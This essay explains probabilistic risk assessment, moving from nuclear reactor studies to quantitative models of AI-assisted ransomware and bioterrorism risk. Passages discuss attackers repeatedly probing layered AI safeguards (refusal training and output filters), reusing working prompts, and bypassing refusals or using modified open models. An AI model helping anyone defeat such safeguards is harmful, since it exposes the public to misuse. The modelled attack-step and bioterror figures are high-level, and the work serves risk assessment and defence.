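FVᵢ = (R − R[pᵢ = 0]) / R

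RAWᵢ = R[pᵢ = 1] / R

For the cooling system with the shared cause, the results are:

| Event | Probability | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared failure of both pumps | 1 in 1,000 | 85% | 850 |
| Valve sticks | 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 850 |
| Separate failure of the first pump | 9 in 1,000 | 7% | 9 |

The valve contributes little to the risk because it almost never sticks, so making it even more reliable would achieve much less than separating the pumps. But the plant should inspect it carefully, because if it did stick there would be no cooling at all. Neither measure of importance uses the intervals around the probabilities, so finding the most uncertain value requires an uncertainty share.

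### The 1975 estimate

The first full PRA of commercial reactors was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years. They estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or an average of one every 200 years in a country with 100 reactors. They expected most melts to kill nobody in the short term, and put the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year.

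The team gave these probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way, so the chance of a core melt could be from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. In the executive summary, the team told the public that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people. They conceded that no one could prove the list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

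### What the reviewers found

After two years of controversy, the Commission appointed a seven-member panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) endorsed event trees and fault trees as a method. The panel could not tell whether the probabilities in WASH-1400 were too high or too low, but was certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated". It considered the factor of 5 too small but did not propose another.

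Some of the flaws critics attacked turned out to matter little. Rasmussen's team had fitted lognormal distributions to almost everything, including data that did not look lognormal. The panel disliked this but estimated that it would rarely cause an error of more than a factor of two or three in a value.

The treatment of common-cause failure was much worse. For example, the team estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail to insert. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods were independent, all three would fail 1 time in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred caused the other two rods to fail, all three would fail 1 time in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. The ordinary average is about one in two million, or 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues saw no good reason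 for the team's choice, and wrote that its arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

The two models differed by a factor of a million, and that difference was the best available measure of the team's uncertainty. The team averaged the models into a single figure, which hid the difference, and never carried the difference through to the final error bounds. The panel recommended giving upper and lower bounds in such cases. It also cited an actual case in which inspectors in Germany found the whole shutdown system out of order during a test of an American-designed reactor. One such failure in 659 reactor-years implied a failure rate per shutdown four to five times the one in WASH-1400.

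The team also made an extrapolation error by analysing two reactors in detail and applying the results to about 100 without widening the range. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated chance of a meltdown after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten. Many other reactors had no such device in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978.

The clearest structural error involved fire. In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables and disabled many supposedly independent safety systems at once. Yet WASH-1400 did not identify fire as an important way for an accident to start. The panel was not convinced by the report's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error contributed almost nothing to the total risk.

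An appendix analysed the Browns Ferry fire and estimated a 1 in 300 chance that it could have melted the core. Part of the calculation concerned four pressure-relief valves that had stopped working after five and a half hours because the tank they shared ran out of compressed air. The analysts assumed instead that the valves failed at random at a constant rate, which implied a 63% chance of an earlier failure. Lewis and colleagues noted that by the same reasoning, a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

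Other errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The operators at Browns Ferry had saved the reactor by improvising, but the study gave almost no credit for improvisation. It also adopted many of the cautious assumptions that regulators use. Because there were errors in both directions, the panel would not say whether the total was too high or too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which compared the panel's work with reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the mean in WASH-1400 was probably 12 times too high and the error bars 13 times too small. The industry's reviewers and the panel thus disagreed about whether the direction of the error could be known, but both thought the ranges were far too narrow.

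The uncertainty range was also too narrow at the stage that turned radiation doses into deaths. The panel thought that an upper limit of about five times the study's values, and certainly no more than ten times, would cover most of the scientific disagreement about delayed cancers. It blamed the narrow range on the choice of advisers, who did not represent the full range of specialists' views.

WASH-1400's ranking of dangers proved more useful than its absolute probabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disavowed the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, which rescued the study's reputation, according to the Commission's short official history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). WASH-1400 had found that small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error were important contributors to the risk, and six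 months before the accident the Lewis panel had complained that regulators were neglecting these findings. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open after a shutdown, and operators who misunderstood the leak cut back the emergency cooling.

### How the 1990 study handled uncertainty

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's next major assessment, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), known as NUREG-1150, covered five plants. It used probability distributions instead of single best estimates for the most uncertain parts of the analysis. The paper *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* describes this as the comprehensive uncertainty analysis that the 1975 study had lacked.

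Many of the distributions came from expert elicitation. For the period after a core starts to melt, four panels considered 14 questions, such as how much hydrogen the melting fuel would produce and what pressure would break the containment. The experts studied experiments and computer simulations before giving probability distributions, and the analysts recorded the experts' reasons. Earlier risk studies also relied on expert judgement, but their procedures and documentation were much less formal.

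The analysts then ran the distributions through the whole model with Latin hypercube sampling, a variant of Monte Carlo simulation that divides each input's distribution into slices of equal probability and draws one value from every slice. Ten Latin hypercube draws always include exactly one value from the top tenth of an input's distribution, while ten ordinary random draws have a 35% chance of including none. This matters when each run of the model takes a lot of computing time and the worst outcomes come from extreme values.

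NUREG-1150 used two measures to apportion the uncertainty. The first was how much the core-damage frequency would change if a particular failure became much rarer, which is similar to Fussell-Vesely importance. The second was how much of the uncertainty each input contributed.

The analysts were also more open about disagreements over structure. Two research programmes had produced different estimates of how often strong earthquakes would strike each site. The Commission's staff considered both sets of estimates equally valid and published separate results for each, which avoided the kind of averaging that had gone wrong with the control rods.

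One example in the report shows how much the choice of scenarios can matter. The mean frequency of core damage from causes inside the plant was 4.1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, close to the 1975 figure, and about two thirds of it came from losses of outside electrical power. Fires added 1.1 in 100,000. Earthquakes, under one of the two hazard estimates, added 19 in 100,000, more than four times as much as all the internal causes together. (The report warns that a mean like this can depend mostly on a few very high values.)

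The argument about omissions continued after NUREG-1150. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors reactor safety, called plant risk assessments incomplete and inaccurate. It objected that the assessments left out damage from ageing, treated reactor vessels as unable to fail, and assumed far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience showed.

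### The same system, analysed by several teams

In the 1980s the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, in Italy, ran a series of benchmark exercises to test how much estimates depend on the analyst. In the first, teams from several countries each estimated the reliability of the same safety system at a real reactor. Their estimates differed widely, partly because they had drawn different fault trees, with different assumptions about what counted as a failure and which shared causes to include. Much of the spread disappeared when every team worked from one agreed fault tree, so modelling choices had caused a large part of it. In a later exercise on operator error, even teams that applied the same method to the same task got very different probabilities.

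A single team's interval normally leaves out this kind of variation. Suppose each team gives an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way, and the teams' central estimates also vary by a factor of 5 either way. A range that allows for both must extend by a factor of about 10 either way.

### The predictions and the operating record

American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island. If the true rate of core melts was 1 in 20,000, the chance of one happening so soon was only about 2%. Worldwide, commercial reactors have now accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years, and five large ones have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is 1 in 4,000, which is five times the central estimate of 1975 and right at the edge of its error band. (Smaller fuel melts in a few early reactors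 would raise the rate further.)

People who defend the estimate object to this count. Rasmussen's team was estimating the risk of American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. One tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. These choices make a large difference, as we can see by supposing that the true rate was 1 in 20,000 and calculating the chance of a record at least as bad as the actual one:

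| What to count | Events | Reactor-years | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every melted reactor | 5 | 20,000 | 0.4% |
| Fukushima as one event | 3 | 20,000 | 8% |
| Fukushima as one event, without Chernobyl | 2 | about 20,000 | 26% |
| American reactors only | 1 | about 5,000 | 22% |

Based on the American record alone, a 90% interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. This range easily includes the estimate, but also rates many times higher.

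Critics can reply that all these exclusions were made after the accidents. Discounting Fukushima is also strange, since a PRA should anticipate exactly the kind of event that defeats many safeguards at once. But operators and regulators made changes to reactors after each accident, so the old record may overstate the present risk. The executive summary of WASH-1400 warned against applying its rate to the reactors of the year 2000, on the expectation that later designs would be safer. If designs keep changing, though, no record will be long enough to test a rate of 1 in 20,000 directly.

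Near misses provide more evidence. In 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of precursors, events that could have led to core damage, from 1969 to 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists recounts that the analysts screened 19,400 incident reports, examined 529 events in detail and found 169 precursors, of which 52 were significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. For each event, analysts take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. They still need a fault tree for those safeguards, but they have real data for part of the sequence.

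### From reactors to AI

One argument for using PRA on AI is that it makes assessors more disciplined. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that current AI assessments examine a few well-known hazards and leave important assumptions unstated. Their version of PRA requires assessors to work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and to write down how each could lead to harm. For novel or rare events they use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because they think the data cannot support precise probabilities. The Lewis panel would probably have approved. It held that fault trees are useful even without good data, since they show how an accident could unfold, as long as nobody is under pressure to quantify what cannot be quantified.

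The same panel also gave critics their best argument when it advised against using PRA for absolute probabilities without an adequate database and a way to quantify the uncertainty. Reactor analysts could at least count pump and valve failures, many of them from other industries. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that modern AI systems do not divide into components with known failure rates, and that fine-tuning or a new release can change how a system behaves. They compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. They conclude that PRA needs new methods, but a sceptic could conclude from the same points that the final number is not worth calculating. The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis panel, had similarly questioned whether analysts could ever sum the known and unknown accident sequences of a system as complex as a reactor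 with enough confidence to show that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

Touzet and colleagues looked at the nuclear industry, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with firm guarantees against the events they consider unacceptable. A reactor's safety therefore does not depend on its probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) alone. Current AI systems are too opaque for strong guarantees, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI whose safety developers can verify. Until such AI exists, AI safety has to rely more on risk estimates than reactor safety relies on PRAs, even though the AI estimates are based on less data.

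Deliberate misuse adds a further difficulty because an attacker can try many times and, unlike a flood in a pump room, learn from the results. Suppose that a developer trains an AI system to refuse harmful requests and also filters its answers. Each safeguard misses 1 harmful request in 100, and a tenth of the misses are shared, so about 1 request in 900 gets past both, as with the pumps. An attacker who tries 1,000 independent requests has a 66% chance of at least one success, compared with about 10% if the safeguards were fully independent. Once a wording works, the attacker can reuse it and share it with others, and it may work on every copy of the system. The failure rate on a fixed set of test requests can therefore be a very poor guide to the rate in use.

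For this reason, risk achievement worth may be more informative than Fussell-Vesely importance when there are attackers. Like the valve in the cooling system, a safeguard that rarely fails in tests contributes little to the calculated risk. But attackers will look for a way to make it fail every time, and risk achievement worth shows how much the risk would rise if they succeeded.

The reactor studies also suggest a way to measure dependence between AI safeguards. A developer can collect the harmful requests that got past the refusal training and check how many of them the filter also misses. If the safeguards are independent, the filter should miss 1 in 100 of these, the same rate as for any other harmful requests. If a tenth of the failures are shared, it will miss about 1 in 9. This test needs far fewer requests than waiting for both safeguards to fail by chance, but the developer would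 have to repeat it whenever the model or the attackers' methods changed.

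## SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

In December 2025 SaferAI published one of the first attempts to apply the methods of reactor risk studies to AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models of cyberattacks in which the attackers use AI. In the simplest, an amateur gets into a company's email and redirects its invoices. The other eight cover theft of data, theft of passwords, floods of traffic that knock a service offline, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large power utilities, and a state's theft of weapons designs. The team favoured attacks that are common and realistic and in which it expected AI to help, so uplift in most of the nine is not evidence that AI helps with most kinds of cyberattack.

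Each model multiplies four stages, which the team calls risk factors:

expected loss per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each step. The step names come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. In the model of ransomware against small companies, the baseline has ten criminal groups making 200 attempts each per year. The best guesses for the uncertain steps are initial access 60%, execution 50%, privilege escalation 70%, discovery 85%, lateral movement 65%, collection 90%, command and control 90%, exfiltration 85% and impact 80%. Multiplying them gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, with $650,000 for recovery and the rest for the expected ransom.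 The baseline loss is therefore about $100 million a year.

### Guesses inside the baseline

The figure of ten groups comes from a small risk model of its own. The team assumed 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its makers, and took roughly a third of them to be ten-person groups. It then kept the 40% that target companies of the right size, the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29% of those that break in through a software flaw. The range runs from 1 to 40 groups because the team set three of these fractions low at the same time for the low end and set the same three high for the high end.

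Multiplying extremes like this makes a range too wide, as in the fraud example. If the three fractions had independent 90% intervals, the number of groups would vary by a factor of about 9 instead of 40. But the figure of 700 never varies, although it comes from guessed headcounts for eight of roughly 80 ransomware brands.

The team estimated the number of attempts per group per year by three methods, which gave 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. It got the two higher figures by dividing a number of successful attacks by an assumed success rate of about 10%. With the model's own rate of 6.4%, they would be about 550 and 625. The calculation also makes the number of attempts depend on the success rate, while the simulation treats the two as independent. If the true success rate is lower than the team thinks, criminals must be making more attempts to produce the same number of victims, so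 overestimating the success rate and underestimating the attempts partly cancel.

Murray and colleagues compared the result with outside data. Their baseline implies that 100 criminals collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. At that rate, the 3,000 people they think work as affiliates would collect $600 million. The analytics firm Chainalysis reported $813 million in ransoms for 2024. The comparison is a useful check on the order of magnitude, but it tests only the product of the model's factors, and ransoms make up a fifth of the damage in the model.

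### From a benchmark score to a risk factor

To add AI to the baseline, the team needed to link each factor to something measurable. It looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and chose two. Cybench consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and the fastest human team's time on each exercise measures its difficulty. BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Its tasks have no reliable order of difficulty, so the team had a large language model (LLM) rank them in four ways and combined the rankings.

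The team then assigns one benchmark to each factor. It uses BountyBench for the number of actors, the number of attempts, initial access, execution and privilege escalation, and Cybench for lateral movement, impact, extortion and the two kinds of damage. Some of these pairings are weak. The team admits that neither benchmark suits ransom negotiation, and chose Cybench because its cryptography tasks give some indication of the quality of the encryption.

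The experts estimated how likely a ransomware group would be to complete a given step if an AI system could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. They did this for five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve relating benchmark performance to each factor. With ten factors, that makes 50 sets of estimates per expert. To save effort, the team did not ask about steps with a baseline of 85% or more. AI therefore cannot improve discovery, collection, command and control or exfiltration in this model, although raising all four to 100% would multiply the chance of success by 1.7.

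A real AI system does not solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the team also needed a rule for placing it on the curve. The best BountyBench result it knew of in October 2025 was 12.5%, from OpenAI's Codex coding agent running the o3 model. Codex had found five of the flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. Counting up from the easiest task, the ranks (1 + 2 + 3 and so on) add up to 105 after 14 tasks and 120 after 15. The team therefore treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

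The human experts had assessed only five BountyBench tasks, so the team looked for the hardest of those below 14th place. It used a task ranked 13th in the paper's text but 16th in its table of chosen tasks. If the table is right, the team's rule required a task ranked 3rd, and the experts' figures for "state of the art" AI describe a more capable system than intended.

On Cybench the mismatch goes the other way. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 tasks it attempted, which the team converted to the easiest 48% of the full set. The nearest suitable task for the human experts had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes to solve. For the simulated experts, who assessed more tasks, the nearest had taken 43 minutes. So "state of the art" describes a slightly different AI system for each group.

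These scores are more than a year old, and the leading models have since largely solved Cybench. The best BountyBench detection score was still 12.5% in December 2025, when *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) took its data from the BountyBench leaderboard, but nobody had been adding newer models to that leaderboard. SaferAI's study also has a "saturated" setting, for an AI system that can do the hardest chosen task on both benchmarks, and this is now the better guide to what attackers could use. The curve ends at that setting, so an AI system far beyond the hardest task gets the same estimate as one that only just solves it.

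SaferAI accepts much of this. A critic commented under its summary of the work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, that benchmark scores reveal little about the likely impact of a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. SaferAI replied that the reliance on two benchmarks was "probably the main limitation". It is working on adding other evidence, such as attacks on simulated networks and records of real incidents.

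### From ranges to a distribution of losses

For each factor and task, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The team treats the best guess as the mode, the most likely value, because research on elicitation suggests that people tend to report the mode and find it easiest to judge. Multiplying modes generally doesn't give the mode of the product, so the team fits a distribution to each answer and samples from it.

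Probabilities get a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean either way. Numbers of actors, numbers of attempts and dollar amounts get a PERT distribution. This is a beta distribution stretched between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*, with mode *m* and

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

A computer adjusts *a* and *b* until the distribution matches the expert's range as closely as possible. Unlike the lognormal, a PERT distribution has a maximum, *b*, and assigns zero probability to any larger loss per attack. That is a strong assumption when a few losses may be far larger than the rest, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such losses separately in future.

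Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. Suppose expert A thinks AI doubles all four factors and expert B thinks it changes none of them. The combined result should then be a 16-fold increase in losses in half the runs and no increase in the rest, for a mean multiplier of 8.5. If the simulation picked an expert afresh for each factor, only one run in 16 would reach a 16-fold increase, and the mean would be about 5. Most runs would also mix the two experts' estimates into a view that neither holds.

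This preserves the link between a single expert's estimates, but the draws within each expert's set are independent. Real-world links between the factors are therefore still missing, unless the experts happened to allow for them.

### Which factor accounts for the uplift

The team used Shapley values to divide the increase in losses among the factors. In the hospital example, where undoing each effect of AI separately overstated the total, the extra attempts add $5 million if they are counted first and $10 million if they are counted second, for an average of $7.5 million. Easier entry adds $10 million and $15 million respectively, averaging $12.5 million. The two averages add up to the total increase of $20 million.

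Murray and colleagues apply this to the logarithm of the loss, where the order stops mattering. Let z be the set of factors that AI has already changed, and let U and B be a factor's mean with AI and at baseline. The value being divided is

f(z) = log (product of U for the factors in z × product of B for the others)

When one more factor x joins the set, its B changes to U and everything else stays the same:

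f(z ∪ {x}) − f(z) = log U(x) − log B(x) = log (U(x) / B(x))

The set z has dropped out. Every order gives the same answer, so the average is simply the logarithm of the factor's own multiplier. The team then divides each logarithm by the sum of their absolute values. With four invented multipliers:

| Factor | Multiplier | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1.5 | 0.41 | 27% |
| Attempts per actor | 1.2 | 0.18 | 12% |
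| Chance of success | 2 | 0.69 | 46% |
| Damage per success | 0.8 | −0.22 | −15% |
| **Expected loss** | **2.88** | **1.06** | |

The absolute values of the shares add up to 100%, but the shares themselves add up to only 70% because some are negative. The 46% for the chance of success is therefore its share of the total movement, up and down. Its share of the net increase in the logarithm would be 66%.

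The shares also don't measure how much the expected loss rises. If every multiplier in the table were replaced by its square root, the expected loss would rise by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.9, but the shares would be identical. A chart of these shares for nine scenarios can therefore make a trivial change in one look as large as a huge change in another.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with October 2025 AI than at baseline, and the increase was largest for the amateur's invoice fraud. No factor consistently contributed the most to the change. A factor that accounted for most of it in one scenario often had a small or negative share in another, and the number of attempts never had the largest share. The most influential attack steps were execution, impact, initial access, lateral movement and privilege escalation, again without a consistent pattern.

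A different calculation identifies where attackers fail most often. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* takes the negative logarithm of each step's chance of success and divides it by the total for all steps, so the steps most likely to fail score highest. In the small-company ransomware model, privilege escalation was a bigger obstacle than lateral movement at baseline, but the order reversed with the AI of late 2025. The baseline ranking is surprising because the best guess for the chance of success is higher for privilege escalation (70%) than for lateral movement (65%). This is probably because the range for privilege escalation extends much further down, to 25%, which lowers its mean. A defender's priorities could therefore depend on whether the calculation uses means or best guesses.

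### When a narrower range looks like an effect of AI

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated loss fell when attackers gained access to AI. The drop partly reflects the estimators' argument that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and is partly an artefact of the ranges.

The baseline came from published data and expert review, and many of its ranges were wide and lopsided. LLMs produced the uplift estimates for these scenarios, often with much narrower and more symmetrical ranges. Suppose the baseline number of actors has a PERT distribution with a minimum of 0, a mode of 10 and a maximum of 50, which gives a mean of 15. An LLM then estimates that with AI the minimum is 6, the mode is 11 and the maximum is 18. The mean falls to 11.3, so the multiplier is 0.76. The attribution therefore assigns the number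 of actors a negative contribution, even though its most likely value rose by 10%.

Murray and colleagues describe this effect but did not measure how much of the decline it caused. The effect isn't limited to those two scenarios, because each multiplier divides one kind of estimate by another. Any difference in how the two sources set their ranges will look like an effect of AI, and can inflate uplift as easily as reduce it. Having the same estimators redo the baseline in the same session and format would remove most of the problem.

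### Which factor accounts for the uncertainty

In a separate analysis, the team estimated how much each of the four factors contributes to the uncertainty in losses. They used Borgonovo's delta, which measures the average change in the distribution of losses when one factor becomes known. They concluded that all four contribute to a similar degree, and learning any one of them would leave much of the distribution unexplained.

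The conclusion is stronger than that observation can support. In the fraud example, the amount stolen had a delta of only 0.42 while accounting for 70% of the variance on the log scale. The percentiles that the team published for the small-company ransomware model, with simulated experts and the AI of October 2025, allow a rough calculation of log-variance shares:

| Factor | 90% interval | Ratio of top to bottom | Approximate uncertainty share |
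|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 4 to 58 | 16 | 28% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 71 to 588 | 8 | 16% |
| Chance of success | 0.4% to 15% | 34 | 46% |
| Damage per success | about $0.4 million to $2.1 million | 5 | 10% |
| **Loss per year** | **$9 million to $1.7 billion** | **about 200** | **100%** |

The interval for damage is an approximation that combines the recovery cost with the expected ransom. The lognormal formula predicts a ratio of about 185 for the yearly loss. The team's simulation gave about 200, so the approximation seems good enough for this purpose.

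No factor dominates here either, but the chance of success matters more than four times as much as the damage. Three of the attack steps, execution, initial access and privilege escalation, account for about nine tenths of the spread in the chance of success. Researchers would do better to study those steps before the cost of recovery. These results assume that the simulated experts' ranges are accurate, which there are good reasons to doubt.

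### Human experts and simulated ones

The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated the factors for the small-company ransomware model, discussed their answers in an online workshop, and estimated again. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight models, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate the uplift as five imaginary specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

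The small-company model is the only one with estimates from both the human panel and LLMs. The LLM probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but the LLM estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the total uplift was also much larger, in some cases more than ten times larger.

Moderate disagreements can produce such a gap because the estimates are multiplied. If the estimates for actors, attempts and damage are each 55% lower, their product is 11 times lower. Five step probabilities that are each 6% too low reduce the chance of success by only 27%. Close agreement on probabilities is therefore weak support for using LLMs in the other eight models, because probabilities near their maximum leave little room for disagreement, and the quantities could be wrong by much more.

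The gap does not establish that the LLM was wrong. The nine humans also disagreed widely about quantities, more so as the tasks got harder. One gave a value a third of the baseline they had been shown, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as they should if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts did this and others hardly did. The LLM was even less consistent, sometimes estimating less uplift from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though it was told in the prompt that this system could solve the easier ones too.

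Lorenz and Fritz, of the CISPA research centre in Germany, later repeated the expert panel with two other LLMs. At the highest capability level, the human experts' median estimate for the number of actors was 30, up from a baseline of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimated 27 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 estimated 175, although both listed the same obstacles to new criminals entering the market, such as law enforcement and limited places in ransomware schemes. So LLMs do not share a tendency to estimate quantities cautiously, and the choice of LLM alone could have changed this factor 6.5-fold.

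The imaginary specialists, or personas, add much less variety than the LLMs do. In the first round, different personas on the same LLM gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart on average, while the same persona on different LLMs gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the panellists saw a summary of each other's answers, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, while the gap between LLMs fell only to 4.4. Five personas on one LLM are closer to one expert than to five, so the spread among their answers is a poor measure of uncertainty.

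Lorenz and Fritz had LLMs predict the scores of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks with known results. The two strongest LLMs were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. But the ranges the LLMs called plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. If the ranges in SaferAI's models are too narrow in the same way, the yearly loss is more uncertain than it appears, and the shares in the table above could be in the wrong order.

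One error came from the wording of a question about the size of the ransom. The worksheet gave an average payment of $550,000 and a payment rate of 30%, and the task was to estimate the mean ransom over all successful attacks. The human experts instead estimated what paying victims hand over, starting from $550,000. Four of the five personas on each LLM multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, which is arguably the correct reading of the question. Discussion made the mismatch worse, because the one Claude Opus persona that had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after being shown that it was an outlier. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona started near $550,000, and GPT-5.1's medians came within 6% of the human ones.

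The ambiguity was worth a factor of more than three, and no analysis of the final ranges would have revealed it. Lorenz and Fritz found it by reading the LLMs' reasoning. (SaferAI's own simulated experts seem to have used the same interpretation as the humans, since their most likely ransom was about $630,000.)

### Factors with a share of zero

A factor that has the same value with and without AI has a multiplier of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The Shapley attribution therefore gives no share to anything the modellers held constant or left out, however important it is.

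Defence is the largest omission. The models assume that companies' defences stay the same however good the attackers' AI becomes. Suppose that, in the example with the four multipliers, companies respond by cutting the attackers' chance of success by a third. The multiplier for the chance of success falls from 2 to 1.33, and the overall increase falls from 2.88 to 1.92. The share of the chance of success falls from 46% to 26%, while that of the number of actors rises from 27% to 37%, so the number of actors now appears to matter most.

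If attacks become very profitable, their number could soar. If losses mount, companies and governments will spend more on defence, and the easiest victims will run out. The critic in the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* considered these reactions more important than any dependence between the existing factors, and doubted that multiplying narrow estimates works better than asking experts for the total. SaferAI agreed that the models' biggest drawback for now is probably that they are static. It had considered using copulas to link the factors, but the experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link, and bad estimates might do more harm than good.

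The models also leave out AI developers' safeguards. They assume that every attacker has full use of the AI system, either by getting round its refusals or by using a modified open model. Murray and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that determined attackers could get past the safeguards of the time. They suggest adding a factor for the chance of obtaining access as safeguards improve. Without it, developers cannot use the models to estimate how much risk a better safeguard would remove, although choosing safeguards is one of the main decisions the models are meant to inform.

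The models treat each step as either a complete success or a complete failure. A group that steals a company's files but fails to encrypt them counts as having failed and caused no damage, although some criminals now extort money with stolen files alone. A clumsy success at one step, such as getting in but leaving traces, also can't make the next step harder in these models. Attacks that nobody attempts today are another difficulty, because their baseline is zero and multiplying zero by any number still gives zero.

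SaferAI has not yet checked the models against real incidents. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggested reviewing a model if it predicts a tenfold increase in damage but yearly losses do not visibly change. A smaller increase would be hard to detect. In the surveys by the security company Sophos that the team used for its baseline, the average ransom rose 2.6-fold in one year and later halved in another. Swings of that size could hide an AI effect like the factor of 2.88 in the example, or be mistaken for one.

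## GovAI's model of AI-assisted bioterrorism

SaferAI could compare its ransomware baseline with the ransoms that criminals collect each year. No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic, so an estimate of that risk can't be checked in the same way. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a risk model built for the research non-profit GovAI. The model covers one narrow scenario, in which a single person, or a group of up to five that takes no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation, makes and releases a virus that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

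Righetti puts the baseline probability at 0.15% a year, or one such epidemic in about 670 years. If AI systems crossed two hypothetical thresholds and developers added no new safeguards, the probability would rise to 1.05% a year, or one in 95 years, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. AI would cross the first threshold if, in a controlled trial, it raised the share of people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree who can complete a demanding virology task by 10 percentage points. It would cross the second if it helped such people write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rated as satisfactory.

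### Six factors and three groups

The model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × escalation × deaths per epidemic

"People" are those with a given level of training and enough money. Laboratory success is the fraction of them who could make a known virus under good conditions. Operational success is the fraction of those who could also manage everything outside the laboratory, including staying undetected. Intent is the rate at which people devote at least a month to such an attack, and escalation is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic. Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for biology PhDs with laboratory training, holders of science and engineering bachelor's degrees, and everyone else. These are the baseline values, with 90% intervals in brackets:

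| Factor | Biology PhDs | Bachelor's degrees | Others | Evidence, as Righetti rates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) | High |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) | Low |
| Operational success | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) | Medium |
| Intent, per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) | Low |
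| Escalation | 20% (10–40%) | same | same | Low |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | same | same | High |

Of the 150,000 PhDs, about 20,000 could carry out an attack (150,000 × 20% × 65%). At 0.3 attempts per million people per year, this group would make an attempt about once in 170 years, and one attempt in five would cause an epidemic. PhDs account for roughly three quarters of the baseline risk, although bachelor's graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one.

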